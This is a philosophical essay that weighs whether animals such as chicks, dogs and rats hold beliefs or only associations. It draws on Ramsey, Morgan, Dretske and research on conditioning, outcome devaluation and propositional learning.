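Ramsey then put this kind of belief aside, without wishing to belittle it, because he wanted to discuss beliefs that people express in words or other symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) presents Ramsey as treating the chicken's belief as a disposition to act. Ramsey himself wrote that the mental part of the belief consists of "parts of the chicken's behaviour". Read literally, this means that leaving the caterpillar alone is the belief, so the belief cannot explain why the chicken does it.

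#### What Morgan saw

More than thirty years earlier, C. Lloyd Morgan had watched real chicks learn what to avoid. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he describes chicks he hatched in an incubator, so they had no mother to copy. One chick, about eighteen hours old, pecked three times at its own droppings, shook its head and wiped its bill. Ten minutes later it began to peck at them again but stopped short and wiped its bill anyway. Another, a few days old, ran off with a bee, dropped it, and would not pick it up again, though it came back to look. The chicks also learned very quickly to avoid ladybirds and the gold-and-black caterpillars of the cinnabar moth.

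Morgan accepted that the sight of the caterpillar brought its nasty taste to the chick's mind. But he warned against supposing that the chick thinks of the caterpillar as an object with two qualities, its stripes and its taste. People make these distinctions, and it is almost impossible to describe the chick in human language without them. For the chick, he thought, one bit of experience simply calls up another. If Morgan was right, "this caterpillar is poisonous" has more structure than anything in the chick's mind. Ramsey's definition doesn't require any such structure, so the chick can still have the belief under that definition. Whether this counts for or against the definition depends on whether we want it to describe what is going on in the chick or only what the chick's behaviour is useful for.

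#### Useful for what?

Morgan's chicks also raise a problem about the word "poisonous", because they had only learned that something tasted nasty. Suppose that a kind of caterpillar tastes foul but is nourishing. Leaving it alone is useful if what matters is avoiding a horrible mouthful, and then the chick's belief that such caterpillars are nasty is true. But leaving it alone is a mistake if what matters is getting enough to eat. We can't say when an action is useful without deciding what counts as a benefit, and the natural choice is whatever the animal wants. Likewise, if the dog loved baths, hiding from them would never do it any good, and we could not use Ramsey's definition to work out what it believed.

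The philosopher J. T. Whyte tried to build this into a general theory, called success semantics. On his view, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action caused by the belief and a desire together will fulfil that desire. This makes the content of beliefs depend on the content of desires, so he needed a way to say what an animal wants without mentioning what it believes. He proposed starting with simple desires, where what an animal wants is whatever makes the desire go away and also makes the animal more likely to repeat what it did. (The second condition is needed because a sedative would get rid of the dog's urge to hide, but the dog would not have wanted a sedative.) He used these desires to work out the content of some beliefs, and then used those beliefs to work out the content of the remaining desires. Chandler, in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, argues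 that this procedure cannot give the right results.

Even so, the first step is close to how experimenters find out what animals want, which is by seeing what they will work for. The dog's urge to hide may subside because it has stayed dry, because the towel has gone back in the cupboard or because its owner has left the room. An experimenter could make these happen separately and see which of them makes the dog hide more often in future. We could then work out roughly what the dog wants, and so roughly what it believes, without assuming any belief at the start.

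Another difficulty is that a true belief does not guarantee success. The dog may hide because it rightly believes a bath is coming, and its owner may still pull it out by the collar. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, objects that this reply fails on either reading. If we mean a belief that an agent must have in order to act, there may be no such belief, because the agent only needs not to expect failure. If we mean whatever belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

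Nanay prefers Ramsey's original, modest claim about simple cases. He applies it to the states that immediately guide a movement, such as the one that directs a hand towards a cup, and he does not think these states are beliefs. So although he defends Ramsey's idea, his version would not show that the chicken has a belief.

### Teaching an animal that it is wrong

In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), Bennett suggests that a state is more like a belief if the animal can be educated out of it, which has to be judged over a longer period. Hume's dog passes this test easily, because it changes its expectations when the beatings follow a different gesture.

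Two of Morgan's ducklings passed as well. Morgan gave them a tin of water on a black tray at the same time every morning. On the sixth morning he gave them the tin empty. The ducklings scooped at the bottom, sat in it, and threw imaginary water over their backs for ten minutes. The next morning they gave up after about three minutes, and the morning after that they searched the tin briefly and walked away.

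Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts that the ducklings' association between the tin and water will weaken each time no water comes with the tin. Bennett's test picks out one feature we expect of a belief, that it gives way when the evidence goes against it, and some associations have that feature. Anyone who thinks that belief and association exclude each other will say that the ducklings have merely unlearned an association, but Bennett's test allows a state to be both.

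The test is useful only if we can tell correction from forgetting. Morgan once threw a stick for a fox terrier, which ran into nettles while carrying it. Afterwards the dog would not touch that stick, but it fetched another one repeatedly. After a couple of hours' walk it picked up the first stick without hesitation, even though nothing had happened in the meantime to show it that the stick was harmless. Its reluctance seems to have worn off with the pain, whereas the ducklings changed their behaviour after finding an empty tin each morning.

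We also have to make sure that the animal encounters the evidence. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed, so Solomon's dogs didn't clearly fail the test when they kept jumping the barrier long after the shocks had stopped. Similarly, a man who avoids a bridge because he believes it is closed won't learn that it has reopened, and we don't conclude that he has no belief about it. To test the dog under the bed fairly, its owner would have to fetch the towel in front of it, keep the dog in the room, and dry the dishes.

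Learning can also help an animal meet Bennett's unity condition, which rules out belief when a single mechanism explains the behaviour. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue fails the condition if one fairly simple mechanism controls both when the tongue moves and where it goes. A chameleon that learned not to flick at flies behind glass would not fit that mechanism. It might still fit a slightly more complicated one, so being able to learn does not guarantee that an animal meets the condition.

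### Dretske on the dog and the towel

Fred Dretske wanted to show how the meaning of an inner state could help explain what an animal does. He adopted Ramsey's comparison of a belief to a map by which we steer. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains his theory using the example of a rat that learns to press a lever when a light is on. The theory could also be applied to the dog.

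1. Some state of the dog's brain, C, occurs when the towel comes out and hardly ever otherwise. C therefore indicates that the towel is out, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of good growth. It also indicates anything else that reliably goes with the towel, including, for now, a bath.
2. At first, C has nothing to do with hiding. The dog sees the towel and goes on chewing its toy.
3. One day the dog happens to crawl under the bed while the towel is out, and this puts off the bath. Crawling under the bed at any other time gains it nothing.
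4. After this has happened a few times, C begins to cause the hiding.
5. C has acquired control over the hiding because of what it indicates. Indicating this is now its function, and a state with that function represents what it is supposed to indicate.

Dretske distinguished between two kinds of cause. The sight of the towel is the triggering cause of the hiding, because it explains why the dog hides now. The dog's history is the structuring cause, because it explains why the sight of the towel makes the dog hide instead of wagging its tail. In an example from Lockery and Stich, a friend has wired a thermostat to his garage door so that the door opens as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature explains why the door has just opened, but not why the friend connected it to a thermostat, perhaps to let his dog out in warm weather. The friend did the wiring for his own reasons, but in the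 dog that hides, learning makes the connection, partly because of what C indicates.

This improves on Ramsey's definition because the belief, or "proto-belief", is now something inside the dog that makes it hide. It also improves on Hume's argument, since it explains what learning has to do with content.

#### How a learned state can be wrong

Bare indication leaves no room for mistakes. If the tree did not grow well that year, the wide ring doesn't indicate that it did. But a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A fuel gauge that is stuck on full still has the function of showing how much fuel there is. Likewise, once C has the function of indicating a bath, the dog is mistaken if C occurs when there is no bath.

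Morgan came across what may be a real example. He blew soap bubbles for several dogs to chase, and most took little notice. One hid under the furniture and would not come near them. This dog hated being washed, and people had to drag it out of hiding for each wash. Morgan suspected that a bursting bubble had filled its nose with the smell of soap. If so, then in Dretske's terms, the smell produced an internal state that had come to make the dog hide because that state indicated a wash. The bubbles then produced the same state when no wash was coming. Morgan admitted that this might have been a coincidence, since other dogs that hated washing did not react this way.

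Dretske is less clearly justified in saying that C represents the bath. In the standard example, the rat's inner state comes to represent that the light is on, and nobody says that it represents the food. By analogy, the dog's state represents only that the towel is out. On that reading, the dog that hides on a dish day is not mistaken, because the towel is out, whereas it is mistaken if C represents a bath. C indicated both the towel and the bath while the dog was learning, so we need a reason to choose between them.

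One reply is that only the bath explains why hiding was useful. If baths had come without towels, hiding would still have helped, whereas a towel without a bath would have given the dog nothing to escape from. This seems right to me, but it relies on Ramsey's question of when the behaviour was useful, rather than the question of what C was correlated with. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a bath follows the towel only one time in five. The dog might still learn to hide whenever it sees the towel, because hiding takes little effort and baths are horrible. C would then have come to control the hiding without being a reliable sign of a bath. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks some of its failures point towards a better theory.

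Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's theory fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning quite well, but they regard it as a poor model of human belief. A woman's belief that the library closes at six, which she read on a poster, suggests why. No reward has ever connected this belief to any movement of hers, and it may never affect anything she does. On Dretske's account, the dog's state gets its meaning from the behaviour it came to control, and many human beliefs have no such history. Lockery and Stich do not count this against the theory as an account of animals. They suggest that there may be several kinds of representation, and that psychologists should stop treating the animal kind as a simple version of ours.

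### Jellyfish, severed spinal cords and peas

If learning turns an inner state into a belief, everything that learns by association has beliefs. The Caribbean box jellyfish has no central brain. It lives among mangrove roots and has four small sense organs, each with six eyes and about a thousand nerve cells. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on its wall. To a jellyfish, the grey stripes would look like distant roots. At first the animals often bumped into the wall. Over seven and a half minutes, they increased their average distance from it by about half, halved their collisions, and made about four times as many successful turns to avoid one. The researchers then showed moving grey bars to a sense organ on its own. At first it did not respond to pale bars. After the researchers paired the bars with a weak electric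 pulse in place of a collision, it produced the signals that make a jellyfish turn away. These results all come from one group, so it would help if others repeated them.

Part of a spinal cord can learn too. In the 1990s James Grau's group cut the spinal cords of rats, so that no signals passed between the brain and the hind legs, and then gave one leg a shock whenever it hung down. Within half an hour the rats were holding that leg up for longer and getting fewer shocks. Other rats, which received the same shocks regardless of where the leg was, did not learn to hold it up. They also failed to learn later, when holding it up would have reduced the shocks. In 2024 Aya Takeoka's group reported a similar result in mice, which learned within ten minutes and still held the leg up the next day.

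The evidence for plants is much weaker. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings learned to use the breeze from a fan as a sign of where light would appear. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and analyzed the results without knowing which treatment each plant had received. Markel did not find the effect. Claims about learning in single cells are also disputed.

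The leg is an awkward case for Dretske because it fits his account so well. A signal from the leg indicates that the leg is hanging down, the shock depends on that position, and the signal comes to cause lifting because of what it indicates. By his five steps, the spinal cord represents that the leg is down. To avoid saying that the cord believes this, he has to appeal to his further requirement of an integrated set of indicators. That requirement could exclude the leg even though the leg has learned.

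Ramsey's definition is even broader. Turning away is useful to the jellyfish if and only if something solid is close, so by this definition the jellyfish believes that something solid is close when it turns away. The general form of the definition does not mention learning, so it also applies to bacteria that swim away from oxygen. This need not have worried Ramsey, who was only describing one meaning of an ambiguous word. But a definition this broad is a weak reason to say that the chicken has beliefs in any sense that interests the sceptic.

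The jellyfish also passes Bennett's test, since experience taught it to stop treating pale stripes as distant. Bennett can still use his unity condition to exclude both the jellyfish and the leg. Hume can exclude the leg if the rat no longer feels it, because on his account a belief begins with an impression. He applied his theory to lower as well as higher "sensitive beings". He would have to include the jellyfish if it has sensations that bring ideas to mind, but nobody knows how to find out whether it does.

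We could accept that jellyfish and spinal cords have very simple beliefs, but then we would mean much less than most owners do when we say that a dog believes a bath is coming. If we want to attribute beliefs to the dog but not to the rat's leg, we need something like Starzak and Newen's requirement that the state not be tied to one response. The signal from the rat's leg can only make the leg lift. A dog that expects a bath might also turn down a biscuit that its owner holds out from the bathroom, and might ignore the towel on a day when it has already had its bath.

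## Can an association be true or false?

A dog that sees its owner pick up a towel may believe that a bath is coming. If the owner only wants to dry the dishes, that belief is false. The dog's association between towels and baths may be strong or weak, helpful or unhelpful, but it doesn't seem to be something that could be false.

Jerry Fodor objected to Hume and his successors that an association, unlike a thought, cannot be true or false. Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière set out this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose one man thinks that toucans are green, and another only associates the idea of toucans with the idea of green. The best-known toucans are mostly black, so the first man is largely wrong about them, but the second has made no mistake because he has not attributed a colour to anything.

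Making the link stronger doesn't help, because it only makes green come to mind more reliably. Adding more links doesn't obviously help either. Someone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey, and the two thoughts would lead her to treat Audrey very differently. But both thoughts contain the same three ideas, and if she has only links among them, it is hard to say which thought she is having.

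Associations often work better in one direction than the other. People who always hear "salt and pepper" go from salt to pepper more easily than from pepper to salt, and toucan may bring green to mind faster than green brings toucan, since green is also associated with grass, moss and tea. These differences come from the order in which people heard the words and from how many other associations compete, not from which idea is the subject and which is the property.

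Rescorla thought that conditioning could produce more structure than this, because his pigeons had linked a signal to the combination of red and stripes. But his result shows only that one of the linked items can be structured. Researchers still disagree about whether association could also have built that structure.

### Four meanings of association

The objection is easy to overstate, because people use "association" for four different things.

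| What is associative | What this would mean for the dog | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The dog has changed because baths have followed the towel. | No. The dog could have learned a proposition this way. |
| Structure | What the dog has retained is a link between towel and bath. | Yes. |
| Transitions between thoughts | The dog goes from one thought to the next without inferring anything. | Only to the step. The thoughts themselves could be true or false. |
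| Implementation | Connections between nerve cells do all the work. | No. Connections could carry out reasoning. |

Someone could hold all four views, though perhaps nobody has. They are separate claims, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. For instance, the child whose father always makes dinner could learn a proposition by association.

One thought can lead to another by association even when both are propositions. Mandelbaum and Millière imagine someone who thinks that the coffee shop is cold and then that Russia should annex Idaho, perhaps because Idaho makes him think of the cold. He hasn't inferred the second thought from the first, but he could still be right or wrong about the coffee shop. An inference can also turn into an association. A woman may at first reason each week that it is Tuesday, the bins go out on Tuesdays, and so the bins go out today. After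 a few years, "it's Tuesday" brings "the bins go out today" to mind without the reasoning, and that thought is just as true as when she inferred it.

A network of simple connections can carry out the step-by-step operations on symbols that Fodor thought reasoning consists of. Human and dog brains may both be networks of this kind. That would not prevent their states from being true or false, just as a supermarket receipt can show the wrong total even though it is only ink on paper.

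A sceptic who says that the dog has "only formed an association" must therefore mean that the dog retains only a link. Neither watching the dog learn nor finding the connections in its brain will establish this.

### Changing a link and changing a mind

Mandelbaum and Millière describe a way to tell a link from a proposition by how it changes. On the usual view, only two procedures weaken a link. One is extinction, in which the cue appears without the outcome, as when the owner takes out the towel every evening to dry the dishes. The other is counterconditioning, which replaces a bad feeling about something with a good one, or the reverse. For example, the owner might bring out the towel with a plate of chicken.

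Reasons should not affect an associative link at all. If someone offered you $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper, salt would still make you think of pepper. Locke noticed this in the seventeenth century, and wrote that once a combination of ideas is settled, "it is not in the power of reason to help us". A propositional belief, by contrast, should change as soon as there is good evidence against it.

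A person can have both a belief and a learned association about the same thing. Suppose a man eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and becomes violently sick. He believes the fish itself made him ill. When he learns that somebody had poisoned it, he drops that belief at once, but the smell of lutefisk still makes him nauseous.

Social psychologists have used this test on implicit attitudes, the quick, unreflective likes and dislikes that most of them took to be associations. In one experiment, people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. When they then learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, their implicit attitude to him changed immediately from bad to good. If the attitude were only a link between the man and something bad, changing it should have taken many pleasant experiences of him. Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that two negatives can also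 cancel out in implicit attitudes, as they do in logic. People often warm to someone their enemies dislike, although two links to something bad should make that person seem worse.

The test is harder to use on a dog, because nobody can explain to it that the towel is for the dishes. But it can still come across evidence. Suppose it watches its owner load the bathtub into a van and drive away, and a week later she takes out the towel in the kitchen. Nobody has shown it the towel without a bath, or given it chicken when the towel came out. If it stays where it is, then neither extinction nor counterconditioning has changed its reaction. (The tub should never have been in the kitchen, or the dog might stay put merely because something it used to see there is missing.)

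A change in the dog's reaction without further experience of the towel would not be enough. Holland and Rescorla's rats, for example, reacted less to the signal for food once they had come to dislike the food, but the link they had learned between the signal and the food may have stayed the same.

We can conclude less when a creature fails the test than when it passes. Many people know that a glass floor is safe but still can't make themselves step on it, so a creature can fail and still have beliefs. Extinction is also less final than usually thought, since fears that seem gone can return without warning. The old link may survive while the animal learns a new one that holds only in certain places. So if a dog stops hiding in the kitchen but still hides at the groomer's, we can't conclude much about whether its fear is propositional.

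### Do people condition themselves by reasoning?

In *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009) argue that even people have no mechanism that automatically links mental representations. On their account, someone who hears a tone before each shock becomes nervous at the tone because they have worked out that it predicts the shock. Perception and memory retrieval may be unconscious, they say, but the learning comes from reasoning with propositions.

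Some of their evidence comes from experiments with instructions. In 1937 S. W. Cook and R. E. Harris told people that a shock would follow a signal. The signal then made their palms sweat, even though they had not had to learn the connection from a series of shocks. Experimenters can measure this reaction because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. In 1970 D. M. Colgan found that telling people no more shocks will come can also reduce the reaction. A mere link between the ideas of the signal and the shock would not explain both effects, because "the signal will not be followed by a shock" also brings the two ideas together, yet it makes people calmer.

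If learning takes reasoning, people should also learn less well when they have something else to think about. In 2003 De Houwer and Tom Beckers gave people a second task to do while they learned which cues went with an outcome. When the second task was harder, people showed less of the blocking that Kamin had found in rats. Presumably they were too busy to work out that the new cue added nothing. If blocking were automatic, it would be odd for a distraction to reduce it.

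*Associative Learning as Higher Order Cognition* (De Houwer, Hughes and Barnes-Holmes, 2015) explains how reasoning could produce blocking. Suppose a patient gets a rash whenever he eats prawns, and gets the same rash when he eats prawns and peanuts together. If peanuts also gave him a rash, the two together should have given him a worse one. They didn't, so peanuts are probably harmless. This reasoning also fits Kamin's finding that rats did learn about the added light when he made the shock stronger, although the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains that finding equally well.

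The two explanations make different predictions when people have reason to reject a step in the argument.

- The argument works only if the cues are causes. In 1992 Michael Waldmann and Keith Holyoak found less blocking when they told people that the cues were possible effects of the outcome. A disease can put two substances into the blood as easily as one, so the second substance is not redundant. (De Houwer and Hughes also cite a 2005 study by Francisco López and colleagues as evidence on the other side.)
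- The argument also assumes that two causes together do more than either alone. In 2005 Beckers and colleagues first showed people other cues that had no greater effect together than separately. These people then showed much less blocking.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not distinguish cues that are causes from cues that are effects. It treats a substance that causes cancer and a substance that cancer causes alike, as signs of cancer. A doctor needs to know the difference, because filtering the substance out of the blood might prevent the disease only if the substance causes it. De Houwer and Hughes think the most important difference between propositions and links is that a proposition specifies how two things are related, which is why it can be true or false.

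People can also learn a rule and apply it to new combinations. In a 1998 experiment by David Shanks and Richard Darby, people learned which foods gave a patient an allergic reaction. Some pairs of foods caused a reaction only when eaten separately, and others only when eaten together. People then learned that two new foods each caused a reaction alone. Those who had done well in training tended to predict that the pair would be safe. If they had only linked each food to a reaction, the pair should have seemed more likely to cause one.

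These experiments are strong evidence that people sometimes learn propositions during conditioning, and most researchers on human learning now agree that they do. They are weaker evidence that people learn only in this way.

### Learning that makes no sense as reasoning

In *Associations and Propositions*, McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014) hold that people have both a reasoning system and a simpler one that forms associations. Because the two systems usually lead to the same behaviour, they look for cases in which learning goes wrong in a way that reasoning would not. They suggest describing an experiment to people and asking what a participant would learn. If actual participants learn something quite different, their learning probably doesn't come from reasoning about the events.

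In one experiment, Anthony Dickinson and colleagues first gave rats a cue followed by two shocks, then the same cue together with a new one, followed by a single shock. The rats became more afraid of the new cue than rats that had received one shock throughout, even though the drop from two shocks to one suggested that the new cue had prevented a shock. People made a similar mistake when they went through a long series of foods and allergic reactions, but not when experimenters showed them the whole pattern.

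What people say they expect can also differ from how they react. In a 2012 experiment, people saw the same picture on every trial, and a shock came with it half the time. After several trials in a row without a shock, they said a shock was more likely, but their palms sweated less at the picture. After several shocks in a row, they said a shock was less likely, but their palms sweated more. If their sweating depended on their belief that a shock was coming, it should have risen and fallen with that belief.

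According to McLaren and colleagues, Mitchell and his co-authors accept that this is among the best evidence for two systems. Several recent shocks might make anyone jumpier, whatever they had learned about the picture. However, an earlier version of the experiment, which had extra controls and used puffs of air to the eye instead of shocks, gave the same result.

In other experiments, people learned to press one key for a bright green patch and another for a slightly darker one. Those who had worked out the rule and could state it did better as the test shades became brighter or darker, since the difference was easier to see. The others, like pigeons, did best with shades slightly beyond those in training and no better than chance with the brightest and darkest ones.

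Links can explain this odd pattern. Suppose that what someone learns about each shade spreads to similar shades. A shade slightly brighter than the bright patch then evokes most of the tendency to press the "bright" key, and little of the opposite tendency because it is far enough from the dark patch. A much brighter shade is too different from both patches to evoke much of either tendency.

People can even show competition between cues that they seem not to have noticed. McLaren and colleagues asked people to press a key for whichever of two circles had just filled in. For one group, both the order of previous trials and a flash of colour helped to predict the next circle. This group learned about the order but apparently not about the colours, although a second group, for whom only the colours were helpful, did learn about them. Afterwards, the first group correctly guessed which colours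 had been helpful 44 per cent of the time and the second group 45 per cent, when chance was 50. It would be hard to explain the difference in learning by supposing that only the second group had reasoned about the colours.

De Houwer and Hughes reply that irrational learning is compatible with propositions. Someone may have learned that a picture means a shock, stopped believing it, and still have the old proposition come to mind when they see the picture. This is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because rational learning then counts in its favour and irrational learning doesn't count against it. A proposition that comes to mind whenever the picture appears, whatever the person now believes, also behaves very much like an idea linked to the picture by association. De Houwer and Hughes acknowledge that such a theory would be associative in one sense. It seems more likely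 that people learn in both ways, even if it is often unclear which is at work.

#### Two levels of description?

The two sides may be compatible. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009), a reply to Mitchell and his co-authors, argues that reasoning with propositions must have some basis, and that a structure built from links could plausibly provide it. Links and propositions would then be descriptions of the same learning at different levels, just as "the fridge hums" and "the compressor vibrates" can describe the same event. De Houwer and Hughes would also count a model built from links as propositional if it successfully represented how things are related.

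This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that finding links in the brain rules out beliefs. But it doesn't settle the disputes about particular experiments, such as whether the sweating of people's palms follows their stated expectations. Either result would be just as interesting even if links ultimately explained both.

### From people to animals

Much of the evidence that people learn propositions has no direct counterpart in dogs, because dogs can't follow instructions about shocks or tell us whether they regard the towel as a cause of the bath. McLaren and colleagues add that some animals clearly do learn by forming links. When the sea slug *Aplysia* learns, the connections between its sensory and motor nerve cells become stronger or weaker, and it shows blocking too. It would be surprising if only sea slugs learned this way. In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than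 it solves*, Mitchell and colleagues maintain that their propositional approach is compatible with evolution and neuroscience, but it was originally a theory of human learning.

De Houwer and Hughes draw a more modest conclusion about animals. They use "associative learning" to mean an effect, a change in what an animal does because events go together, and leave open what happens in the animal's mind to produce it. In their example, chimpanzees chose between a token that brought food only for the chooser and one that also brought food for a second chimpanzee. The chimpanzees more often chose the token that fed both, and the experimenters took this as a sign of concern for others.

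The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested a different explanation. Each piece of food came in a wrapper, so the chimpanzees may have come to like the sound of unwrapping, which the generous choice produced twice. This is a good reason to doubt that the chimpanzees were being kind. However, De Houwer and Hughes point out that it does not show that the chimpanzees had only formed links, since they may have learned *that* one of the tokens was followed by more unwrapping.

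De Houwer and Hughes conclude that anyone who uses associative learning to argue against higher mental processes must first show that no such process produced the learning. This standard is one-sided, because if pairings could have produced either a link or a proposition, we have no more right to assume the proposition than the sceptic has to assume the link. But De Houwer and Hughes do show that explaining the dog's hiding by the baths that followed the towel doesn't settle whether the dog has a belief.

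Some evidence suggests that animals represent relations. Many species can learn to choose whichever of two pictures matches a third, and then do so with pictures they have never seen. A learned link to any one picture can't easily explain this, because the right choice depends on whether two pictures are the same. Rats, like people, show less blocking after experience with cues whose combined effect is no greater than the effect of either alone. Researchers disagree about whether this involves reasoning.

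But animals are much worse at relations that don't depend on how things look. Suppose we reward a person for choosing a star when she sees a cross, and a circle when she sees a star. Without further training, she may well choose the cross when she sees the star, and the circle when she sees the cross, as if the three shapes meant the same thing. Despite many attempts, researchers have found very little evidence of this in other animals. Some blame the experiments. Others think the ability requires a long history of learning, much of it involving language, that only people have.

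Derek Penn and colleagues, whom De Houwer and Hughes quote, suggest that propositions have several features that need not occur together, such as specifying relations, assigning roles to things, and allowing new conclusions to follow from old ones. Animals may have something like some of these features but not others. We could then ask whether the dog represents the towel as coming before the bath, whether it can distinguish its own bath from the other dog's, and what it can work out from either, without first deciding whether it has propositions in the full sense.

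### Maps without sentences

The objection we began with is right that a bare link is neither true nor false, but that doesn't mean only something like a sentence can be true or false. A map of a park is wrong if it puts the pond north of the gate when the pond is really to the south, even if the map has no words on it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that thought could take a map-like form.

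Unlike a link, a map depends on how its symbols are arranged. Swapping the symbols for the pond and the gate makes it a map of a different park, just as swapping Audrey and Max produces a different thought. A link between pond and gate would only make someone who thought of one think of the other, without indicating where either was.

The dog's expectation could have a similar structure, with time in place of space. A dog that kept track of intervals, as the rats that combined two of them seem to have done, would have something like a timeline with a bath marked ten minutes after the towel. On a day when the towel is for the dishes, the timeline would be wrong. This would be so even if the dog's brain stored the timeline as a pattern of links, since the pattern could be inaccurate even though no single link was. If the dog hid because of where the bath was on the timeline, it would be using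 the timeline much as a walker uses a map.

A state like this would still leave out much that a sentence can express. If a map shows no pond, the park may have none, or it may be that nobody looked. Mapmakers can avoid this ambiguity, for instance by using a separate colour for ground they know to be empty, and in conditioning, a cue can become a sign that an outcome won't come. But a map has no obvious way to show that the pond is either behind the café or beside the gate and not both. Drawing a pond in each place would show two ponds, and drawing both faintly would show only that the mapmaker was unsure.

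A map also has to put things somewhere. We can say that a bone is buried in the garden without knowing where, but to mark it on a map, we have to choose a spot. It is also hard to show on a map that there would have been no bath yesterday if it hadn't rained. If a dog's expectations worked like a timeline, it could be wrong about the bath it expects in ten minutes, but it could not think that it will have another bath some day.

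## Which experiments separate belief from habit?

A dog that hides because it expects a bath and a dog that hides out of habit behave the same way as long as baths carry on as before. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect only one dog's behavior. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends on two things.

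- **What the animal has learned about the relation between its action and the outcome.** If the action stops producing the outcome, or starts to prevent it, the animal should change what it does.
- **How much the animal now wants the outcome.** If the outcome loses its value, the animal should stop, even if the action would still produce it.

These experiments test for an instrumental belief, a belief that doing one thing brings about another. The dog's would be that hiding prevents baths. A dog could believe this without believing that a bath is coming, and vice versa. For example, a dog that has found hiding useless might lie trembling on the rug, quite sure that a bath is coming. So a dog whose hiding fails these tests may still expect a bath.

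### Rats that went off their pellets

Dickinson and Christopher Adams published the classic test of the second condition in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how it worked.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The rats ate some of the pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds of this they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also had the injections, but not straight after eating the pellets they had worked for.
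3. Both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the others. They could not have learned in the last step that pressing now led to something nasty, because no pellets came then. If past pellets had merely strengthened a link between the lever and pressing, the illness should not have weakened that link. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were horrible.

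Adams reported the following year that this depends on how long the rats have been pressing. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they disliked them, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. On Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, a rat could press a lever because of a belief during its first week and out of habit during its fourth. So it makes little sense to ask whether rats or dogs in general act on beliefs without saying which action we mean and how often the animal has done it.

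Long training doesn't always have this effect. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that some animal experiments have repeated Adams's result and others have not. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when they had just drunk some. The effect is even harder to produce in people. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that after three days of training, people kept pressing a key for a snack even when they had just eaten their fill of it, but three later studies failed to repeat this.

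Many people in those later studies kept pressing after eating their fill, whether they had trained for one day or three. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks and making one outcome a loss. Far fewer people seemed to act out of habit, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood which outcome had become a loss. Likewise, if the dog still hides after a series of pleasant baths, we have to check that it has come to like baths before we call the hiding a habit.

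#### Finding out what one no longer likes

Rats may also need to discover that they have gone off something. In the early 1990s Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill just once, after a session of pressing for sugar water. The rats later pressed as much as ever unless they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. People sometimes do the same, when they order a dish that once made them sick and find that they can't swallow it. (Robert Rescorla found that a single illness could be enough without a second taste, and the difference may depend on how directly the rats could get at the reward.)

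Balleine and colleagues then showed that illness can affect two actions in one sequence differently. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar water. Half the rats had the injection straight afterwards, and half had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away did the second action less than the other rats, but the first just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action.

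Balleine and colleagues think Pavlovian conditioning influences an action close to the reward, while an earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the reward. If so, an action can change with the value of its outcome even if the rat has no belief about what the action does. A dog that stopped hiding once it liked baths might have stopped only because the towel now made it think of something nice. So we also need to test Heyes and Dickinson's other condition.

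### Chicks in the looking-glass

An animal may approach food without any regard for what approaching it achieves, even when it seems to be acting on a belief and a desire, like a cat that wants its dinner and thinks the bowl is in the corner. An experiment with 40 hungry young chicks suggests this. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put them one at a time in a straight runway with a food cup they knew. A machine moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so each step towards it left them a step further away. To reach the cup, they had to walk away and let it catch up.

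The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. Those that drove the cup away by chasing it reached it on 35 per cent of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22 per cent when everything they could see moved with it. Chicks for which the cup moved half as far as they did succeeded on 99 and 94 per cent, respectively. On the last day Hershberger switched the machine off, and the chicks that had been driving the cup away reached it almost every time, so they had not been too weak or too full to try.

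One chick in the harder condition did learn. It faced the side wall, kept its head up and sidestepped until it was level with a piece of shiny tape above the cup, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But whenever it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, until it gave up the chase and went back to sidestepping.

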